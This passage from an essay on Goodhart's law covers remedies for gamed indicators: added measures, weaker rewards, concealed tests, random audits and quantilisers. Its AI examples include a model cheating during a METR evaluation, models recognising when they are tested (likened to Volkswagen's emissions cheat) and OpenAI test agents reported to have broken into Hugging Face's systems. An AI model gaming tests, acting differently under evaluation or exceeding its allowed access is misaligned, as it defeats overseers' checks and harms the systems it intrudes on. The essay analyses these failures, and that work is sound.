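| Test wrong from the start | The test rejects good work or accepts bad work | Experts find the fault before anyone has trained for the test |

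Only gaming during training is clearly an example of Goodhart's law. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy was a useful guide until optimizing for it changed the answers it was used to score. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions was a poor guide on that task from the start, and it would mislead even if nobody cared about the score.

Leaked test questions are a less clear case of Goodhart's law. A company that trains its system on the questions to raise its score is doing what the teacher in Greenville did when she gave her class the answers. But the code in SWE-bench Verified was public, and developers had other reasons to train on it, so a system could have learned the solutions without anyone trying to raise its benchmark score.

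Several faults can occur together. Sahoo and Shenk's legal reward was wrong from the start because it ignored correctness, and training on it made the answers much worse. METR's case is harder to classify because the cheating happened during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to cheat from training that rewarded passing tests by any means, but METR didn't trace the origin of the behavior. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra involve none of these faults, because each is accurate for its own harness.

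### From AI systems to institutions

The experiments show that pressure on an indicator can first improve the property it is meant to measure and then damage it, even when nobody is dishonest or afraid for their job. An education ministry therefore can't infer from early gains that a stronger reward would also help.

The numbers from these experiments don't carry over to institutions such as hospitals. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare two methods of training even the same system, and nobody has an equivalent measure of the pressure on a hospital. The 19.3% reported by Karwowski and colleagues is also not an estimate of how many targets backfire.

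The experiments leave out any concern that people in institutions may have for unmeasured work, which might delay the damage, and their ability to falsify records, which might make it begin sooner.

Of the earlier cases, England's limit on waits for planned operations came closest to such an experiment, because the government lowered the limit in steps. Propper and colleagues found no fall in the quality of care, so if there was a peak, England may not have reached it. But their data can't show how much further the government could have lowered the limit before patients were worse off.

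## What keeps an indicator useful after it becomes a target?

An education ministry that rewards schools for their mathematics scores may suspect that the schools are neglecting science. It could test science as well, reduce the reward, change the mathematics test, inspect a few schools at random, or stop rewarding scores above a certain level. Each remedy has a different effect on what the mathematics scores leave out, and each has a drawback.

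| Remedy | Effect on the discarded dimensions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure more | Some of them now count | The rest may get even less attention |
| Reward less | People gain less by neglecting them | People may also work less |
| Change or conceal the indicator | Nobody knows which ones are safe to neglect | Scores are harder to compare and depend more on luck |
| Audit a random sample | Anyone who neglects them risks discovery | Inspections take time and can make pay less certain |
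| Limit the pressure | They stay closer to their usual values | Some real improvements never happen |

### Measuring more dimensions

Suppose the teacher with 10 hours a week has four tasks instead of two, all equally valuable to the school. As before, her output in each is the square root of the hours she spends on it. She gives a task a weight of 1 if a test covers it and 0.2 if not.

| Tasks tested | Hours on each tested task | Hours on each untested task | G |
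|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.93 | 0.36 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 4.81 | 0.19 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 0.13 | 5.80 |
| 4 | 2.50 | none left | 6.32 |

Each new test raises G but takes time from the tasks that are still untested. Each untested task gets 21 minutes a week when there is one test, but the last untested task gets only 8 minutes when there are three. If that last task is essential for pupils, the extra tests may do more harm than good.

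Some dimensions of performance will probably always go unmeasured. The neuroscientist Oliver Braganza gives practical reasons in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. An indicator has to be available in time for the decision, so a journal can't wait to see whether other researchers replicate a result before accepting the paper. Limited money also restricts how many questions a test can include or how many reviewers an article can have. He adds that any indicator people compete on becomes a target, which would include new indicators added to measure what the old ones miss.

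Nguyen argues in *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology) that large-scale data collection needs standard categories, which limit the kind of information it can gather. A ministry could define creative thinking as the number of ideas a pupil lists in five minutes. Every school could apply that definition, but it would miss most of what a good teacher means by the term. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) describe a similar trade-off in psychology, where making a measure more legible can make it less faithful to what it is meant to measure.

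Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recommend keeping several measures separate so that each constrains the others. For an automated hiring system, they would measure how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still performs well with new kinds of applicants.

But an employer choosing between two hiring systems still has to rank one above the other, which implies a judgment about how much accuracy to trade for equal treatment. The World Bank's B-READY leaves this kind of weighing to its readers. Another option is to set a minimum for each measure. With a minimum of 50 for both teaching and research, university B from the earlier example passes and A and C fail. These minimums prevent a high mark in one from making up for a very low mark in the other, but they don't rank the universities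 that pass.

### Weaker rewards

A weaker reward gives people less reason to neglect the dimensions the indicator leaves out, though the ministry still learns nothing new about those dimensions. The extreme case is a fixed wage, with no reward tied to the indicator.

If the teacher with two tasks cares about both equally, a reward that adds 10% to the weight she gives basic skills leads her to move about half an hour to them, and G falls by only 0.1%. If the reward doubles the weight, G falls by 5%. A reward ten times as large does about 45 times as much harm. Near the best division of her time, the last hour on each task is worth nearly the same, so moving a little time barely lowers G.

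Now suppose that the small reward also makes her work 1% longer and the large one 10% longer. The small reward then raises G by 0.4%, while the large one lowers it by 0.5%. These figures depend on the invented response to the reward, but they show why a weak reward for an indicator can help when a strong one does harm.

Weaker pressure can also mean less real improvement. If even part of the improvement in English ambulance times was real, Wales, which had no star ratings, missed it. Weak rewards can also still encourage cheating. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers' cheating in Chicago responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which also implies that a modest cut in a reward might prevent a lot of cheating.

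An organisation can also drop a target but keep measuring. *Beyond Targets*, a comment on the gaming of New Zealand's six-hour limit for emergency departments, distinguishes the measure of how long patients stay, which a department needs in order to run safely, from the target, which someone outside imposes using that measure. The target is meant to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait. The comment also accepts that the studies which found perverse effects found real improvements too, so dropping a target risks losing those gains.

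### Changing or concealing the indicator

Suppose the ministry can test both basic skills and creative thinking but has money for only one test. If it always tests basic skills, a teacher who cares only about the score spends all 10 hours on them, for a G of 3.16. If it instead chooses the test by coin toss after the school year has ended, she can't tell in advance which skill will be tested, so she does best to spend 5 hours on each. G rises to 4.47, although the ministry still gives only one test.

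This works only for dimensions that the ministry could test. It also makes the results less fair, because a school that is good at basic skills looks better or worse depending on how the coin lands. Results from different years may not be comparable either.

The ministry should also publish the full list of things it might test. If the criteria are secret, people can't know what is expected of them, and an official can choose the criteria afterwards to favour a friend. In the earlier vocabulary example, the ministry could publish all 10,000 words but keep secret which 40 the next test will use, so the only reliable way to raise the score would be to teach more of the list.

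Changing an indicator once may help for only a few years. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, mathematics scores on the new test already looked inflated after three years. Each change also makes it harder to tell whether pupils have learned less or don't know the new format.

Anyone who can recognise a test can behave well during it and differently the rest of the time. Gasser and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. They also report direct evidence that advanced AI models can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them. Even if the questions are kept secret from such a model, the whole situation still has to look like ordinary use.

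### Auditing a random sample

If falsifying a record is worth a week's pay to an employee and being caught costs 50 weeks' pay, falsifying stops being worthwhile once inspectors check more than 2% of records. This assumes that an inspection always uncovers the fraud and that the penalty always follows. If inspectors detect only half of the falsified records they check, they have to check more than 4%.

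In practice the deterrent can be much weaker. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, tested audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. Engineers measured the missing spending by comparing the villages' reported costs with their own estimates. A good deal of money still went missing when an audit was certain. Some of the corruption also shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to punish, as village officials gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

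Audits can discourage neglect of untested skills as well as cheating. If assessing creative thinking in every class is too expensive, the ministry could visit one class in ten at random and pay ten times as much per point in those classes. The expected reward for teaching creative thinking is then the same as if inspectors visited every class, but a teacher's pay depends heavily on whether they visit hers, and she will probably want compensation for that risk.

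If no reward depends on the sample's results, the sample serves as an audit measure. The ministry learns how far creative thinking has declined across the country, but schools have no new reason to teach it. The ministry has to act on what it learns, perhaps by reducing the reward for basic skills, without turning the audit into another target.

### Quantilisers

Another option is to limit how hard a person or system pursues an indicator. AI developers can stop training a system early, or keep updating its objective so that it doesn't pursue any one version for too long.

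Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise method called a *quantiliser*. It starts with a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability, such as how often people choose it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by the indicator and picks at random from the top fraction, q, of the distribution, in proportion to the actions' original probabilities. If the distribution is based on people's choices, the quantiliser behaves as they do when q is 1, and it becomes an ordinary maximiser as q approaches 0.

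Suppose people choose each of 1,000 plans equally often. In 900 of them, the indicator M and the property G are both 5, and in 99 they are both 8. The last plan is a disaster with a G of −100, but its M is mistakenly 20.

| Fraction (q) | Plans to pick from | Chance of the disaster | Average M | Average G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 9.2 | −2.8 |
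| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 20 | −100 |

Picking from the top 100 plans gives the best average here. A maximiser would always choose the disaster.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's guarantee. The expected cost of a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. This holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If k is the average amount by which the indicator overstates the property across the base distribution, then

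average G ≥ average M − k/q

In the example, only the disaster has an error, which is 120 points, so k is 0.12. If q is 0.1, the formula gives 8.12 − 1.2 = 6.92, which is exactly the average G in the table.

This form of the guarantee requires that the indicator never understate the property. Otherwise, errors can cancel out. If the indicator overstates half the plans by 10 and understates the other half by 10, k is zero, but the plans with the highest scores may all be overstated. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out which guarantees remain in other cases. If understatement is limited, the quantiliser keeps a weaker guarantee. If only overstatement is limited, either maximising or imitating people gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

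Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using people's attempts as the base distribution. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the indicator measured how far it leaned forward. A program that maximised the indicator made the robot lean forward and fall over. In the other two, a car had to reach a finish line, and a pinball player could trap the ball to collect points forever.

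The quantilisers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks, but plain imitation did better than the quantilisers in the car task and in pinball, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The clear success was in the robot task, with a quantiliser that imitated the best 1% of about 3,800 human attempts. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation outperforms the alternatives on these tasks is too strong.

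MIRI also notes that a quantiliser is only as safe as its base distribution and does badly in repeated games. If it makes five choices in a row, each from the top 10%, it can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A researcher in a discussion published by Forethought called how to train a quantiliser an open problem.

Institutions can copy the method by drawing lots. A university might admit students at random from the top 10% of applicants. Applicants near the top would then gain nothing by raising their scores further, but those near the cut-off would still have a strong reason to inflate theirs. The guarantee depends on how common bad choices are in the base distribution. If many applicants inflated their scores, they would change how common those choices are, and the guarantee would no longer protect the university as planned.

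### Why failure is often partial

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) try to give a single explanation of Goodhart's law in organisms, markets and organisations. In their account, a *regulator* has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for it. In Hanoi in 1902, for instance, French colonial officials wanted fewer rats and paid residents for each rat's tail. People soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began to breed rats. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released the rats and their numbers surged.

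John and colleagues argue that using a proxy always creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but that the two diverge only if nothing counterbalances or constrains this pressure. They call the divergence *proxy failure* and stress that it is often partial. It can happen without anyone intending it, as in their examples of chemical signals between embryos and mothers and the brain's dopamine signals in addiction.

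Their condition suggests looking for whatever opposes the pressure. A peahen may judge a male's fitness by his tail. A large tail takes food to grow and can make it harder to escape from predators, so a sick male can't easily produce one. Hens who are fooled also tend to leave fewer surviving chicks, so natural selection works against their way of choosing. The tail can remain somewhat informative even if neither check is perfect.

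Competition can also limit how far firms pursue a bad indicator. A company that rewards managers for quarterly returns may neglect its products and lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This check is weak if customers can't judge quality or have no alternative supplier. It also protects only what customers pay for. John and colleagues list profit itself as a proxy for prosperity and well-being, so competition may discourage bad indicators within firms but still push firms to pursue profit when it is a poor indicator of society's well-being.

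Government departments rarely go bankrupt, so they rely more on professional norms, complaints and inspections. Parents will complain if a school drops science entirely, but they may not complain if it teaches the subject badly. John and colleagues suggest that lasting failure can indicate that these opposing pressures are weak. Alternatively, the failure may benefit someone higher up, as the throwaway AI sessions at Meta would have if the company wanted training data.

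The journal published the article with commentaries, some of them critical. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that the account isn't fully general and that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly the system is viewed. The rat bounty that failed the officials worked very well for the breeders. Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, objects that failure in universities has gone further than John and colleagues describe. He describes people who reinforce each other's proxy failures, outsiders who exploit them, and proxies that displace the goal itself. For example, a journal seeking papers and a scientist seeking publications can both gain from work that nobody needs.

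The account also risks circularity, because one can say that something must be constraining the pressure if an indicator still works, and that the constraints were too weak if it fails. It can predict a failure only when someone identifies and measures the constraints beforehand. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentaries, takes them as confirmation that the many cases reflect one phenomenon. But more cases that fit don't test whether the account can predict which indicators will last.

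### Judgement and formulas

The historian Jerry Muller argues in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) that because indicators leave out so much, people should rely less on them and more on judgement. He criticises "metric fixation", the belief that organisations should replace professional judgement with standardised numbers, publish the numbers and attach rewards to them. He still thinks measurement often works well when professionals use it to improve their own work.

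An experienced head teacher who watches a lesson can notice things that aren't covered by any form. Teachers also find it harder to neglect a dimension of their teaching if they don't know what she will pay attention to. Her judgement works like a concealed indicator with many dimensions.

However, research on prediction gives reasons to distrust experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with simple statistical rules, on questions such as how patients or students would do. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%.

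Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas needn't even have carefully chosen weights. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with their professors' later ratings. An equally weighted sum of three standardised measures, including test scores and earlier grades, had a correlation of 0.48. Both figures cover only admitted students, so they don't show how well either method would have done among all applicants.

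Muller and these psychologists can both be right, because most of the formulas in the psychologists' studies were not targets. Psychiatric patients usually didn't know that a researcher would later put their test answers into a formula, so they had little reason to change them. If a university announced that it would admit students by Dawes's sum, applicants would pay for test coaching and choose courses with easy grades. The correlation of 0.48 doesn't show how well the sum would predict after that.

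The formulas also predicted outcomes that researchers could later observe, so they could tell when a formula was wrong. Many performance indicators stand for something that nobody measures separately. A formula that predicts which patients will return to hospital is therefore easier to correct than a score for a school's quality.

An indicator can stay useful after it becomes a target. A lender's credit score rewards people for paying their bills on time, which for many borrowers is the easiest way to raise it, so the score encourages them to do something close to what the lender wants.

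People can also game judgement. An applicant can flatter an interviewer, and a teacher can prepare a special lesson for inspection day. Judges may favour people who resemble them, and nobody can recalculate an impression as Ravallion recalculated the Human Development Index. The studies by Meehl and by Grove and colleagues mostly don't show whether experts or formulas do better when the people being judged are trying to impress.

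Dawes thought experts were good at deciding what to look for and assessing each item but bad at combining the items, so he suggested leaving that last step to a formula. The coma scale already works this way, since a doctor uses judgement to grade each response and then adds the grades. When people have a strong reason to raise the total, someone also needs the authority to question a result that looks wrong. However, in ordinary cases an expert who overrules a formula will often be less accurate than the formula.

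### Two proposals for AI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The economist Daron Acemoglu discusses the case in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). The agents' records included the reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He thinks such behaviour comes less from too much intelligence than from training on poor measures, such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores.

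Acemoglu suspects that each new measure distorts the whole system, because developers keep adjusting the same large model for coding, then legal work, then mathematics. He admits nobody can be sure of this, since the models are so complex and opaque. He proposes using simpler measures, which he expects to be harder to game, and building applications for narrow domains with measures calibrated for each.

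The case for narrow domains is stronger than the case for simple measures. A token count is about as simple as measures get, and engineers inflated it easily. Simplicity makes gaming easier to notice, but it can also leave out more dimensions. A narrow domain limits what the system can change, as a single mould limits the manager of the nail factory. It doesn't guarantee good work within the domain, since Sahoo and Shenk's model handled only legal questions and mostly stopped answering them. But that failure did no damage elsewhere, and Acemoglu hopes narrow domains will contain failures in this way.

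The economist Joshua Gans replied to him in October, arguing in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, so the diagnosis doesn't remove the older worry. He also calls the remedy "anti-experimentation", because people discovered many current uses of AI by trying things that nobody had approved in advance. He would rather deal with harm after it appears, as societies do with people's faults. He acknowledges a personal interest, since restrictions might affect his start-up. His approach is reasonable for harm that people notice quickly and can repair, but much less so for the disasters that the theoretical models describe.

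Gasser and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call oversight as inquiry. They think AI tests will inevitably lose their value as developers and models adapt to them, so they want regulators to study how that happens instead of only replacing each test with a harder one. Warning signs include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and scores that rise while results in ordinary use don't. Under a *sunset clause*, every major test would expire unless someone showed that it still measures what it should.

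Gasser and colleagues compare the danger of relying on faulty tests to what happened with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a slightly misshapen mirror. The contractor had tested the mirror, but the testing instruments were faulty and nobody made an effective independent check. Gasser and colleagues therefore want evaluators with different incentives, and a body whose main job is to evaluate the tests.

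Unlike most of the other remedies, an inquiry can be used to look for things the indicator leaves out that nobody has listed yet. For a platform that tries to maximise user engagement, Gasser and colleagues would bring together engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, as well as whether engagement has risen.

Experiments by Karwowski and colleagues suggest that "inevitably" is too strong, but a sunset clause makes sense even if tests decay often rather than always. Renewing a test is the harder problem, because it requires other evidence about the property, and regulators use tests largely because such evidence is slow or expensive to collect. Gasser and colleagues also concede that no existing institution can work this way yet, so there are no results by which to judge the proposal. Reviewers on a panel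 have the usual weaknesses of judgement, and companies may learn what pleases them. The regulator also has to approve or reject each system by a deadline, even if the panel still disagrees about what counts as harm.
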